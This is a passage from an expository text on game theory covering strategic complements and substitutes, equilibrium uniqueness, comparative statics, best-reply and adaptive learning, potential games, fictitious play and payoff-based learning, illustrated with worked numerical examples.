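Vives and Vravosinos give a simple condition for an aggregative game with decreasing best replies to have only one equilibrium. The slope of each player's best reply with respect to the others' total action must be greater than −1, so that a player responds to a one-unit increase in that total by reducing their own action by less than one unit.

Suppose there were two equilibria and the total was higher in the second. Because no player fully offsets a change by the others, a higher total means each player faces more from the others. Each player then does no more than in the first equilibrium, so the total cannot be higher. If the totals are the same, each player faces the same amount from the others and makes the same choice in both equilibria.

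Without start-up costs, the mines' best replies have a slope of −1/2, so there is only one equilibrium however many mines there are. For the neighbours building a flood wall, the slope is exactly −1, and any division of the 3 units between them is an equilibrium. With start-up costs, the mines' best replies jump, and these jumps violate the condition.

The condition requires all players to respond to the same total. Suppose four farms form a square, with each farm bordering two others, and a neighbour's test plot is worth 0.8 as much to a farmer as their own. Each farmer's best reply is 3 minus 0.8 times the neighbours' total, or zero if that is negative. The slope of −0.8 is greater than −1, but there are three equilibria. Either pair of opposite farmers can test 3 plots each while the other pair tests none, or all four can test about 1.15 each.

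### When better conditions reduce output

A change that raises every player's marginal return raises the smallest and largest equilibria under strategic complements, but it can lower some players' equilibrium actions under strategic substitutes.

Suppose that two mines sell at a price that falls by 1 for each extra unit of their combined output. Let A_i be the price at which demand falls to zero minus mine i's unit cost. Mine 1's best reply is (A_1 − q_2)/2, and mine 2's is (A_2 − q_1)/2. Solving the two equations gives

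q_1 = (2A_1 − A_2)/3,

and similarly for mine 2. If both A_1 and A_2 are 12, each mine digs 4 units. If new machines then raise A_1 by 1 and A_2 by 3, mine 2 digs 5.67 units but mine 1 digs only 3.67, although its own costs have fallen. Its rival's expansion reduces the price by more than the machines save.

Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, give a condition under which no player's action falls when the game's conditions change. Under the new conditions, each player's best reply to the old equilibrium is calculated first, followed by each player's best reply to those first-round actions. If no second-round action is below the same player's old equilibrium action, there is a new equilibrium in which every action is at least as high as before.

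In the example, the first-round outputs are 4.5 and 5.5. Mine 1's best reply to 5.5 is 3.75, which is below 4, so the condition fails. If A_2 had risen by only 1.5, the outputs would have been 4.5 and 4.75 in the first round and 4.125 and 4.5 in the second, so the condition would have held. For these mines, both outputs rise or stay the same exactly when neither improvement is more than twice the other.

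The general proof uses the range of action combinations between the old equilibrium and the first-round actions. Best replies to the bottom of this range are at the top. If the condition holds, best replies to the top are no lower than the bottom, so best replies to anything in between also stay in the range. If best replies vary continuously, the range must then contain an equilibrium.

For small changes we can write the condition using slopes. Let d_i be the amount by which player i's best reply would rise if the others did nothing, and let s_ij be the slope of i's best reply to j's action. The condition holds if, for every player i,

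d_i + Σ_{j≠i} s_ij·d_j > 0.

The first term is the direct effect on player i. The sum is negative or zero and measures how much i would lower its action in response to the others' direct increases.

One of Roy and Sabarwal's applications is a shared fishery. Suppose two people divide their time between fishing and other work, and each unit of time spent fishing earns 12 minus their combined fishing time. If they can earn 1 and 3 per unit of time elsewhere, they spend 4.33 and 2.33 units fishing. To protect the fish, a government raises both outside wages by 20 per cent. The person with the higher outside wage cuts fishing to 2 units, but the other increases it to 4.4 because the fishery is less crowded. Both would have fished less if the higher outside wage had been less than twice the lower.

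Their other main example is a contest in which the contestants who succeed share a prize. More effort by one contestant makes success less valuable to the others, so efforts are strategic substitutes. Everyone still tries harder when the prize grows, however much their costs of effort differ, as long as nobody is already certain to succeed.

With more than two players, the condition can fail even though every action rises. Suppose demand for the output of four identical mines grows, raising the 12 in the price formula to 15. Each mine's output rises from 2.4 to 3. But the first round of best replies would raise it to 3.9 and the second would reduce it to 1.65, so the test is inconclusive.

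Even when the condition fails, the new equilibrium cannot lie below the old one. If nobody did more than before and somebody did less, every player would face better conditions and no more activity from the others. Each player's best reply would then be at least as high as before, which contradicts the assumption that somebody did less.

### Shared and individual changes

When a change affects everyone equally, strategic substitutes dampen the response. If the constant a in the linear game with n players rises by d, the symmetric equilibrium action rises by

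d/(1 − (n − 1)ρ),

which is less than d when ρ is negative. For the mines, ρ is −1/2, so when demand grew from 12 to 15, two mines each expanded by 1 unit instead of 1.5. The table extends this example to other numbers of mines.

| Number of mines | Actual increase per mine | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.73 |

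A change that affects only one player has the opposite result. If mine 1 alone gets cheaper machines that would make it expand by 1.5 units, mine 2 contracts by 1 unit and mine 1 ends up expanding by 2. For two players whose best replies have slopes s_1 and s_2, the player whose conditions change responds by

d/(1 − s_1·s_2).

Two negative slopes have a positive product, just as two positive slopes do, so strategic substitutes amplify changes that affect one player even though they dampen shared changes. If one slope is positive and the other is negative, the product is negative, so the response is smaller than d.

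### Mixed games that are complements in disguise

In the game with two shoe shops and a firm that makes polish, the shops' prices are strategic complements with each other but strategic substitutes with the price of polish. If we reverse the order of the polish maker's prices, so that a lower price counts as a higher action, all six cross-partials become positive and the theorems about complements apply.

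The firms' responses reinforce each other. In equilibrium, shoes cost 3.6 and polish costs 1.2. Suppose a tax would make the polish maker charge 1 more if shoe prices stayed the same. The higher price of polish leads both shops to charge less for shoes, which lets the polish maker charge even more. In the new equilibrium, polish costs 1.2 more than before and shoes cost 0.4 less.

This method works if each pair of players has the same sign in both directions and every cycle in the network contains an even number of negative links. Relabelling a player reverses the signs of two links in every cycle through that player, so it never changes whether the number of negative links is even. If the number is even in every cycle, we can start with any player and relabel everyone whose path to that player contains an odd number of negative links. If all links are negative, every cycle must have even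 length, which is Neary's condition.

### Inspectors and violators

Relabelling does not help when two players' effects on each other have opposite signs. Suppose a factory saves 10 by dumping its waste but pays a fine of 30 if an inspector visits, so dumping gains it 10 without a visit and loses it 20 with one. A visit costs the inspectorate 4 and catching the factory is worth 10, so visiting gains the inspectorate 6 if the factory dumps and loses it 4 otherwise.

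There is no pure equilibrium, because the factory wants to dump only when nobody visits and the inspector wants to visit only when the factory dumps. In the mixed equilibrium, the factory dumps 40 per cent of the time and the inspector visits a third of the time. Each rate makes the other player indifferent between its two actions.

Doubling the fine to 60 would halve the rate of visits and leave the rate of dumping unchanged. Halving the cost of a visit would reduce dumping from 40 to 20 per cent. These results depend on the inspectorate responding to the amount of dumping. If it had instead committed to visiting a third of the time, a fine of 60 would stop the dumping.

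A mixed game can also have a pure equilibrium if actions vary smoothly. *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes* (Monaco and Sabarwal, 2012) analyses a game in which a criminal chooses an amount of crime y and a police force chooses an amount of enforcement x. Their payoffs are √y/(2 + xy) and −kx − y²/x, where k is the unit cost of enforcement. The criminal's best reply is y = 2/x and the police force's is x = y/√k.

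When the cost k is 4, enforcement is 1 and crime is 2. If k falls to 1/4, the police would raise enforcement to 4 if crime stayed the same, but crime falls to 1, so enforcement rises only to 2. The criminal's cross-partial is negative only when xy, the product of enforcement and crime, is less than 6. But the criminal's best reply keeps xy at 2, so it always falls as enforcement rises.

The same pattern can occur between competing firms. Suppose one campsite chooses its price while its neighbour chooses how many pitches to offer. If the neighbour adds pitches, it draws guests away from the first campsite, which then lowers its price. If the first campsite raises its price, more guests want to stay next door, and the neighbour adds pitches. Monaco and Sabarwal attribute this kind of model to Nirvikar Singh and Vives.

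### Equilibrium sets in mixed games

Monaco and Sabarwal show that no equilibrium can lie above another if even one player has a unique best reply that strictly falls whenever any other player's action rises. Suppose that one equilibrium did lie above another. If any of the other players did more in the higher equilibrium, this player would do less, so that equilibrium would not be higher after all. If none of them did more, this player would face the same actions in both and make the same choice, so the equilibria would be identical. The result holds however the other players respond.

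Because of the same player, a change that raises best replies also cannot lead to a lower equilibrium. Monaco and Sabarwal illustrate both results with an example in which an established firm and an entrant choose quantities. The entrant's costs depend on the established firm's output, for example because trained staff move from one firm to the other. The established firm's best reply falls as the entrant expands, while the entrant's best reply first rises and then falls as the established firm expands. The table shows the three equilibria when demand falls to zero at a price of 15, and again when that price rises to 17.

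| | Before: established firm, entrant | After: established firm, entrant |
|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 0.5, 7 | 1, 10 |
| Second equilibrium | 2, 4 | 1.69, 8.63 |
| Third equilibrium | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |

No new equilibrium lies below any old one, but in the second equilibrium the established firm produces less after demand grows.

When two players each choose one number and their best replies slope in opposite directions, a change that raises both best replies can reduce only the choice of the player whose best reply slopes downwards. In the earlier example, the burglar's best reply was 4 minus the number of patrols, and the police force's was to match the number of burglaries, so both chose 2. Suppose longer winter nights make both burglary and patrols more worthwhile, raising the burglar's best reply by 1 and the police force's by 2. Patrols then rise to 3.5 and burglaries fall to 1.5.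 Burglaries would have risen only if the longer nights had raised the burglar's best reply by more than the police force's.

Monaco and Sabarwal prove that, for any such pair of players, this comparison determines whether both actions rise. For games with more players, they give stronger sufficient conditions for every action to rise, and these too restrict only the players with strategic substitutes.

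## Best-reply and adaptive learning

The three mines have only one equilibrium, at 3 units each. But if each chooses its best reply to the others' output last month, they can alternate forever between digging nothing and digging 6 units each. Two mines that behaved the same way would settle at 4 units each. Whether play converges depends on the sign and size of the players' responses, the number of players, and when they revise their choices.

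### Simultaneous best replies

In the linear game, player i's best reply is a + ρ·Σ_{j≠i} x_j, and in the symmetric equilibrium everyone chooses the same action x*. Let d_i be the difference between player i's action and x*. If all players switch to their best replies at the same time, subtracting the equilibrium condition x* = a + ρ(n − 1)x* from the best reply gives

new d_i = ρ·Σ_{j≠i} d_j.

If every player deviates by the same amount d, the other players' deviations add up to (n − 1)d, so each round multiplies the deviation by ρ(n − 1). If all the deviations add up to zero, those of the players other than i add up to −d_i, so each round multiplies player i's deviation by −ρ.

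We can split the deviations into their average and remainders that add up to zero. Suppose the three mines dig 6, 3 and 3 units. The average deviation from the equilibrium output of 3 is 1, and the remainders are 2, −1 and −1. Since n is 3 and ρ is −1/2, each month multiplies the average deviation by −1 and the remainders by 1/2. The mines dig 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units the next month, and 4.5, 3.75 and 3.75 the month after. Their outputs become more alike, but the average output keeps alternating between 4 and 2.

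Play converges from every starting point if both multipliers are strictly between −1 and 1. The multiplier for common deviations is never the smaller of the two in size, so the condition is

−1/(n − 1) < ρ < 1/(n − 1).

*The relationship between stability and uniqueness* (Hefti, 2014) extends this to other symmetric games in which each player chooses one number. Replacing ρ with the slope of a player's best reply to one other player at a symmetric equilibrium gives the condition that determines whether play starting nearby converges to that equilibrium.

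If all n mines deviate from equilibrium by the same amount, each round of simultaneous best replies multiplies that deviation by −(n − 1)/2. The multiplier is −1/2 for two mines, −1 for three and −3/2 for four, so play converges to equilibrium with two mines, alternates forever with three, and moves away from equilibrium with four or more. R. D. Theocharis showed this for linear Cournot competition in 1960.

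| Output per mine | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mines | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 4.13 |
| Three mines | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Four mines | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.06 | 2.91 | 1.64 |

The four mines start close to their equilibrium of 2.4, but the swings grow until they too alternate between 0 and 6.

Under strategic complements, ρ is positive, so a deviation shared by all players shrinks without changing sign. Two shops that both start with a price of zero move to 3, 3.75 and 3.94, approaching the equilibrium price of 4. The linear game has exactly one equilibrium when ρ is between −1 and 1/(n − 1). Within that range, simultaneous best replies can fail to converge only under strategic substitutes.

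### Gradual adjustment

Now suppose that each player continuously adjusts its action at a speed equal to its marginal return:

dx_i/dt = a − x_i + ρ·Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

In the linear game, the right-hand side is the gap between the player's best reply and its current action. A common deviation now changes at a rate of −(1 − ρ(n − 1)) times its size, and deviations that add up to zero change at a rate of −(1 + ρ) times their size. Both kinds shrink if

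−1 < ρ < 1/(n − 1),

which is the whole range in which the equilibrium is unique. For the mines the two rates are −(n + 1)/2 and −1/2, so gradual adjustment converges however many mines there are. A mine that changes its output slowly can respond to its rivals' changes before it has gone too far.

If the mines revise once a month, they must move only part of the way to their best replies for play to converge. When each mine covers a fraction λ of the distance, a common deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − λ(n + 1)/2 each month, so play converges if λ is below 4/(n + 1). Three mines that start at zero and move halfway each reach the equilibrium output of 3 in the first month. Ten mines that moved halfway would overshoot by more each month. If they move a fifth of the way instead, their individual outputs go from 0 to 1.2 to 1.08, close to the equilibrium of 1.09.

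Taking turns also helps play converge. Hefti finds, partly by numerical calculation, that play in symmetric games converges over the same range of slopes whether players revise one at a time or adjust gradually.

One player with foresight can be enough for outputs to converge. Suppose three mines start at zero, and mine 1 correctly predicts that mines 2 and 3 will each respond with 6. Mine 1's best reply is to dig nothing. Mines 2 and 3 next choose 3 each, mine 1 predicts this and also chooses 3, and all three are in equilibrium. Hefti shows that one such player widens the range of convergence in this way as long as there are at most six players. But if all three mines had the same foresight, each would expect the others to dig 6 and would dig nothing every month.

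### Adaptive dynamics under strategic complements

Milgrom and Roberts object that assuming simultaneous best replies attributes "extreme foolishness" to players, who can repeat the same mistaken forecast forever without noticing. They instead study adaptive dynamics, a broad class of learning rules that share the weak requirement that players eventually stop choosing actions only the distant past could justify.

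The formal definition starts with the smallest range that contains everything the players have done since a given date T. An action is justified if no other action would have earned more against every combination of actions in that range. A process is adaptive if, for every T, each player's choices eventually stay between that player's lowest and highest justified actions. For example, if a shoe shop's rival has charged between 3 and 5 since T, the shop may charge anything from 3.75 to 4.25. Simultaneous best replies satisfy the definition, as does Bayesian learning, in which players update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

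Milgrom and Roberts prove that adaptive play in any supermodular game ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria. For the two shops, the ranges that remained when we deleted dominated prices also limit the prices they charge over time. After some date both prices stay within the first range, after some later date within the second, and so on towards 4. In general, play eventually stays within the bounds set by any given number of best-reply rounds from the lowest and highest actions. If each player has finitely many actions, then after some date play stays between the smallest and largest equilibria.

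Every adaptive process therefore converges to the equilibrium when there is only one, but play may not converge when there are several. Suppose one of the two depositors keeps their money in the bank and the other withdraws. Each one's best reply is to do what the other has just done, so if both can change their minds every day, they switch actions every day forever. This is consistent with the theorem, because every outcome of their game lies between the two extremal equilibria.

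Milgrom and Roberts apply their result to managers who run different parts of one firm and all want to maximise its profit. If their decisions reinforce one another and there is only one equilibrium, managers who learn adaptively will reach the firm's best plan without explicit coordination. If there are several equilibria, they may not reach it, even though they have no conflict of interest.

If a game has more than one equilibrium, none of them can attract play from every starting point, because players who start at another equilibrium will stay there. Barthel and Hoffmann (2021) show that, under very general conditions, a game of strategic complements still has at least one locally stable equilibrium. They also give examples of games of strategic complements that have no locally stable equilibrium.

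### Which equilibria play can reach

The bounds in Milgrom and Roberts's theorem do not depend on where play starts. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives tighter bounds for players who start from a particular combination of actions and switch to best replies one at a time.

In the chat app example, Ann and Bob will each join only if the other does, the same is true of Cat and Dan, and Eve will join only if all four do. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have joined and Dan and Eve have not. If Cat revises before Dan, she leaves, and only Ann and Bob remain. If Dan revises before Cat, he joins, and then Eve joins too. The other two equilibria, in which nobody joins or only Cat and Dan do, cannot be reached from this state.

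Neary's method finds the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach:

1. For the lowest, let only players who want to lower their action revise until none of them do. Then let players who want to raise their action revise until none of them do.
2. For the highest, do the same in the opposite order.

In the first phase of the first procedure, everyone who wants to leave the app does so. Each person who joins after that makes membership more attractive to the rest, so nobody wants to leave again and the procedure ends in an equilibrium. This is also the lowest reachable equilibrium, because the people who remain after the first phase would have at least as many reasons to stay along any other path, and so would never leave.

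Neary defines the equilibrium envelope of the starting point as the set of equilibria between these two, and proves that it never expands as players choose best replies, even if several revise at once. If Cat and Dan always revise at the same time, she leaves as he joins, then they swap back, and they repeat this forever. But Ann and Bob stay throughout, because every equilibrium in the envelope includes them.

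Players may be unable to reach some equilibria inside the envelope. In Neary's example, six people each adopt a convention if more than 60 per cent of their neighbours use it. Person 2 is linked to 3, 4 and 6, person 4 is also linked to 5, and person 6 is also linked to 1. At the start, people 2, 4, 5 and 6 use the convention.

The envelope contains all four equilibria, in which the users of the convention are nobody, everybody, persons 2 to 5, or persons 1, 2, 3 and 6. The last is unreachable because it requires person 4 to stop using the convention. Person 5 will continue as long as 4 does, so 4 will stop only after 2 stops. Person 2 stops only if 3 is not using the convention. Without 2, neither 3 nor 6 has a reason to use it, so 2 would never start again.

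Who revises first can determine whether everyone adopts the convention. If person 1 revises first, she adopts it, and universal adoption becomes the only reachable equilibrium, but if person 6 revises first, he drops it, and universal adoption becomes impossible. Neary proves these results for players with two actions and no ties, and notes that the results on reachable equilibria extend to more than two ordered actions.

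### Global stability under strategic substitutes

Two-player games of strategic substitutes become games of complements if we reverse the order of one player's actions, so the theorem about adaptive dynamics also covers the two mines. With more players, we need a different argument.

Suppose that best replies are unique and continuous, and everyone starts at the lowest action. The first round of best replies gives the highest actions that players could justify. The best replies to those actions are the lowest that players could justify from then on, and so on. For the two mines, the sequence is 0, 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.13. Here 0, 3 and 3.75 are lower bounds on what adaptive players will eventually do, and 6, 4.5 and 4.13 are upper bounds.

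The lower bounds rise to a limit y, and the upper bounds fall to a limit z. Since each bound consists of best replies to the previous one, each limit is the combination of best replies to the other. If y and z differ, players who start at y alternate between the two forever. If they are equal, their common value is an equilibrium, and every adaptive process converges to it. Adaptive play therefore converges from every starting point exactly when there are no two-period cycles.

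Deleting dominated actions round by round produces the same bounds, and both y and z survive because each is a best reply to the other. The game is thus dominance-solvable under the same condition. Roy and Sabarwal (2012), in *Characterizing stability properties in games with strategic substitutes*, establish the equivalence of three properties:

- Best-reply dynamics converge when they start from the lowest combination of actions, or from the highest.
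- Every adaptive process converges to the same pure equilibrium, wherever it starts.
- The game is dominance-solvable.

Under strategic substitutes, one path is enough to test for all three properties because it gives both the lower and the upper bounds. Under strategic complements, a path from the lowest actions always converges to the smallest equilibrium, so we also need the path from the highest actions to know whether there is another equilibrium.

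A single equilibrium guarantees dominance solvability under strategic complements but not under strategic substitutes, as *Rationalizability, adaptive dynamics, and the correspondence principle in games with strategic substitutes* (2010) points out. The three mines have only one equilibrium, but their bounds remain at 0 and 6. Each mine can justify any output x in that range by expecting the others to dig 6 − x each. Those mines can justify 6 − x by expecting every other mine to dig x. The mines still reach 3 if they adjust gradually, but they cannot deduce it by reasoning about each other's rationality.

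Barthel and Hoffmann (2017), in *Rationalizability and learning in games with strategic heterogeneity*, extend the bounds to games in which some players' best replies rise and others' fall. In their example, one firm chooses a quantity, and its best reply is 25 plus a third of the other firm's price. The other firm chooses a price, and its best reply is 42 minus a quarter of the first firm's quantity. The next round's upper bound on quantity is the first firm's best reply to the highest remaining price, while the upper bound on price is the second firm's best reply to the lowest remaining quantity. The lower bounds are the best replies to the lowest remaining price and the highest remaining quantity.

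| Round | Range of quantities | Range of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 168 | 0 to 429 |
| 1 | 25 to 168 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 25 to 39 | 0 to 35.8 |
| 3 | 25 to 36.9 | 32.3 to 35.8 |
| 4 | 35.8 to 36.9 | 32.8 to 35.8 |

The ranges shrink to a quantity of 36 and a price of 33, so the game is dominance-solvable and every adaptive process leads there.

The burglar and the police, whose best replies are 4 − x_2 and x_1, respond more strongly, and their bounds never tighten. If both start at zero and revise every month, burglary jumps to 4 in the first month, patrols rise to 4 in the second, burglary falls to zero in the third, and patrols fall to zero in the fourth. This cycle repeats forever. Under gradual adjustment, both would spiral in to the equilibrium at 2.

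### Taking turns and potential functions

The function that showed why mines with opening costs have an equilibrium also explains why taking turns helps. Without those costs, the function is

Φ = Σ(12x_i − x_i²) − Σ_{i<j} x_i·x_j.

When one mine changes its output alone, Φ changes by the same amount as that mine's profit. Suppose the three mines start at zero and take turns making best replies. Mine 1 moves to 6, mine 2 to 3 and mine 3 to 1.5, and mine 1 then cuts its output to 3.75. These moves raise Φ from 0 to 36, 45, 47.25 and 52.3. Each later move raises it further, until the mines approach 3 units each and Φ approaches its maximum of 54. But if all three move from 0 to 6 at the same time, Φ stays at 0, even though each move alone would have raised it by 36.

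In *Potential Games* (1996), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called Φ a potential and studied games that have one. When one player at a time switches to an action that improves their own payoff, each switch raises the potential, so play never returns to an earlier combination of actions. If each player has finitely many actions, play must therefore stop at an equilibrium. The switches need not be best replies, as long as each one is profitable.

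For smooth payoffs on intervals, a potential exists exactly when each pair of players has equal cross-partials in both directions:

∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²u_j/∂x_i∂x_j.

The linear game passes this test whether ρ is positive or negative, so games with strategic complements and games with strategic substitutes can both have potentials. The game between the burglar and the police fails it because the players' cross-partials, −1 and +1, differ.

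A weaker kind of potential must rise whenever a single player makes a profitable move, but not necessarily by as much as that player's payoff. Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has such a function if and only if it has no cycles of profitable moves. If there are no cycles, we can number the combinations of actions so that every profitable move leads to a higher number, and this numbering is a potential of the weaker kind. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* uses this result to study how small errors select an equilibrium.

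Pradeep Dubey, Ori Haimanko and Andriy Zapechelnyuk use an even weaker condition in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* (2006). Their pseudo-potential only has to identify best replies, so it may fall when a player makes a profitable move that is not a best reply. For example, the two neighbours building a flood wall each want a total height of 3. The function 3X − X²/2, where X is the total height, is highest at 3. Whatever one neighbour contributes, the other's best reply is therefore the contribution that maximises this function.

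If best replies are unique and there are finitely many actions, players who switch to best replies one at a time raise the pseudo-potential with every move, so they must reach an equilibrium.

Even when players take turns, best replies do not converge in the ladder game, which has no pure equilibrium. If Ann has the only ladder, Cat buys one because she cannot borrow Ann's. Ann can now borrow Cat's, so she sells her own. Bob can no longer borrow Ann's, so he buys one. Cat then borrows Bob's and sells hers, so Ann buys one again. Bob sells his, and the cycle restarts with Ann owning the only ladder.

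The lending in that game goes only one way, but Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, proves that best-reply paths lead to equilibria if the players' effects on each other are reciprocal. Each player responds to their own weighted sum of the others' actions, and their best reply rises with that sum. The sums can differ between players, but j's weight in i's sum must equal i's weight in j's. The weights can be negative, so the result covers mixed games such as the one between the two shoe shops and the polish maker.

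*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) studies games in which, from every starting point, some sequence of profitable moves leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle. If the actions are finite and chance decides who moves and which profitable move they make, play will eventually follow a sequence that leads to an equilibrium. Fabrikant and colleagues show that a game has this property if it has exactly one pure equilibrium, and so does every game formed by restricting the players to some of their actions. Supermodular games with two actions and no ties also have the property, because Neary's two-phase procedure reaches an equilibrium in at most two moves per player.

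### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the others' past actions, rather than to their latest actions alone.

This stops the three mines from alternating. Suppose none of them digs in the first month. In the second month each expects the others to dig nothing, and digs 6. Average past output is now 3 per mine, and the best reply to that is 3, so they reach the equilibrium in the third month. More generally, each new observation changes the average less than the previous one did, so fictitious play resembles gradual adjustment with shrinking steps.

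Under fictitious play, the two depositors also stop swapping places, but the equilibrium they reach is the bank run. If one stays and the other withdraws on the first day, they swap on the second. Each has then seen the other withdraw half the time, which is more than the 40 per cent at which a depositor is indifferent, so both withdraw on the third day and every day after that.

Fictitious play is an adaptive process, so under strategic complements it converges whenever there is only one equilibrium. Vijay Krishna extended this to games with several equilibria in a 1992 working paper. His proof assumes a particular tie-breaking rule and diminishing returns, meaning that each step up to a higher action adds less to a player's payoff than the step before. In 2008 Ulrich Berger removed the tie-breaking rule and showed that an ordinal version of complementarity is enough. The depositors' game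 satisfies diminishing returns automatically, because each depositor has only one step to take.

Outside these classes, fictitious play converges in some games but not in others. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies of play converge to an equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the coin game, for instance, players go through long runs of heads and tails, but the overall frequency of each side approaches one half. Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in other two-player games. Krishna and Sjöström (1995) find in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* that a continuous-time version cannot in general converge through cycles to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions.

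When fictitious play does not converge, it may settle into a stable cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) gives a fast computational test for whether a cycle is stable. The same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, in which actions that earn more than average become more common. A cycle is stable if every profitable move from a combination of actions in the cycle leads to the next combination. The ladder game has such a cycle. At each of its six stages, exactly one neighbour can gain by buying or selling a ladder.

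## Learning from one's own payoffs alone

To choose a best reply, a mine owner has to know how the mine's profit depends on its output and how much the other mines are digging. Many players know much less. A shopkeeper may see only each day's takings, and not know how demand responds to prices or how many competitors they have. A learning rule is payoff-based if it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs.

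### Small trials and proportional steps

In the published version of their paper (2020), Bervoets and colleagues analyse a payoff-based rule for actions that can take any value from zero upwards. Each round has two stages:

1. Every player tosses a coin and tries an action slightly above or slightly below their current one. In round n, the trial step is 1/(n + 1).
2. Each player sees how their payoff changed and then moves from their original action. They move in the direction of the trial if the payoff rose, and in the opposite direction if it fell. The size of the move is the change in payoff multiplied by the original action.

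Suppose a player's action is 1 and the trial step is +0.1. If the payoff rises by 0.02, the next action is 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.02. If the payoff falls by 0.02, the next action is 0.98.

All players experiment at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of a change in their payoff they caused. Suppose the two mines each dig 3 units, earn 18 and use a trial step of 0.01.

| Trial moves | Change in mine 1's profit | Mine 1's next output |
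|---|---|---|
| Both up | −0.0002 | 2.9994 |
| Mine 1 up, mine 2 down | +0.06 | 3.18 |
| Mine 1 down, mine 2 up | −0.06 | 3.18 |
| Both down | −0.0002 | 3.0006 |

When both mines move the same way, mine 1 learns almost nothing, because the effects of its own move and its rival's cancel out. But the four cases are equally likely, and mine 1's average next output is 3.09. It would choose the same output if it knew its marginal return of 3 and added 0.01 × 3 × 3 to its current output.

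To see why this works in general, let s be the trial step and let ε_i be +1 if player i tries a higher action and −1 if player i tries a lower one. For a small step, player i's action changes by about

s·x_i·[∂u_i/∂x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ε_i·ε_j·∂u_i/∂x_j].

The product ε_i·ε_j is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the spillovers average out to zero. The average change is s·x_i·∂u_i/∂x_i. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum, so play can travel any distance, but each step is smaller than the last, so play can also settle. In the long run, it stays close to a path of the equation

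dx_i/dt = x_i·∂u_i/∂x_i.

The rule still works if only a random subset of players experiments in each round. But the trials must average zero, because otherwise the spillovers would not cancel.

### Resting points that are not equilibria

The average motion stops wherever each player's marginal return or action is zero. These points include every equilibrium and some points that are not equilibria. For example, if both mines dig nothing, neither output changes, even though each mine's marginal return is 12.

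A resting point is unstable if some player i does nothing there but has a positive marginal return. For example, a mine that digs 0.01 units has a marginal return of almost 12, so its output grows at a rate of almost 12 times its current level. Bervoets and colleagues prove that if play converges to a single point, that point is an equilibrium with probability 1. For x_i to approach zero, 1/x_i would have to grow without limit, but near these unstable points it falls on average.

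Multiplying by the current action also keeps players from getting trapped at zero. Bervoets and colleagues give an example in which player 1's payoff is x_1 − x_1²/2 − 2x_2 and player 2's has the same form. In the only equilibrium, both choose 1. If players could reach zero, they would then have to experiment upwards. If both tried 0.1, each would gain 0.095 from their own action but lose 0.2 from the other's, so both would return to zero. The same thing would happen each time they experimented.

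### The result for strategic complements

The abstract of the published paper describes convergence to a stable equilibrium as guaranteed in all games with strategic complements, but the theorem has further conditions:

- Each player's marginal return is positive below their best reply and negative above it, so the payoff has a single peak.
- If one player's action benefits another, the other's action benefits the first, and if one harms the other, the harm is also mutual. The effects can differ in size.
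- Every player has a positive marginal return when nobody does anything.
- The interaction network is connected and does not change with the players' actions, and the cross-partials between linked players are strictly positive.
- The network is not bipartite.

The theorem also does not cover cases in which actions grow without limit. Under these conditions, play converges with probability 1 to an equilibrium that is stable under the average motion.

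Suppose three musicians each choose how much to practise for a joint concert. Musician i's payoff is

x_i·(0.1 + 2m²/(1 + m²)) − x_i²/2,

where m is the average effort of the other two. The best reply is the expression in the first brackets, and there are three equilibria, with common efforts of about 0.14, 0.5 and 1.46. The middle one is unstable because the best reply's slope there is 1.28. All three musicians affect one another, so the network is a triangle, which is not bipartite. The musicians therefore end up at 0.14 or 1.46, even if none of them knows that the others' practice matters. They may still be unlucky, since each earns about 0.01 in the low equilibrium and 1.07 in the high one.

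The three traders who search for partners do not satisfy the third condition, because a trader gains nothing from searching alone. Their idle equilibrium is at zero, and the theorem does not establish whether they reach the active equilibrium.

### Why the network matters

At an unstable equilibrium the average motion is zero, so play can leave only if the random trials push it in a direction in which deviations grow. When two linked players have spillovers of the same sign, the random part of their updates moves both actions in the same direction. In a triangle, the pushes from the three links can combine to move play in any direction, but in a bipartite network the pushes may never move one group up and the other down.

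Bervoets and colleagues illustrate the problem with two players and strategic substitutes. Player 1's payoff is 3x_1 − x_1²/2 − 2x_1x_2, and player 2's is symmetric. In the unstable equilibrium both choose 1, and in each of the other two one player chooses 3 and the other 0. To move from the first to either of the others, one player must raise their action and the other must lower theirs. But with a trial step of 0.01, both actions rise to about 1.02 if the players try opposite directions, and both fall to about 0.98 if both try a higher action. The players therefore stay almost equal. This shows that the usual argument against play settling at the unstable equilibrium fails, but it does not prove that play can settle there.

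Strategic complements remove this difficulty. If one group does more and the other does less, the first has a reason to cut back and the second has a reason to do more, so the deviation corrects itself. The random trials can therefore push play in any direction in which deviations grow. Bervoets and colleagues use this to prove that play cannot converge to a linearly unstable equilibrium on any connected network, bipartite or not. They need the network condition to rule out more complicated unstable sets and so guarantee that play converges.

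The condition on spillovers is necessary even with strategic complements, where two players leave an unstable equilibrium by raising their actions together. If player 2's action benefits player 1 but player 1's action harms player 2, the random parts of their updates have opposite signs and may fail to produce this joint increase.

### Substitutes and concave games

For strategic substitutes there is no equally general theorem, but many such games belong to one of two other classes.

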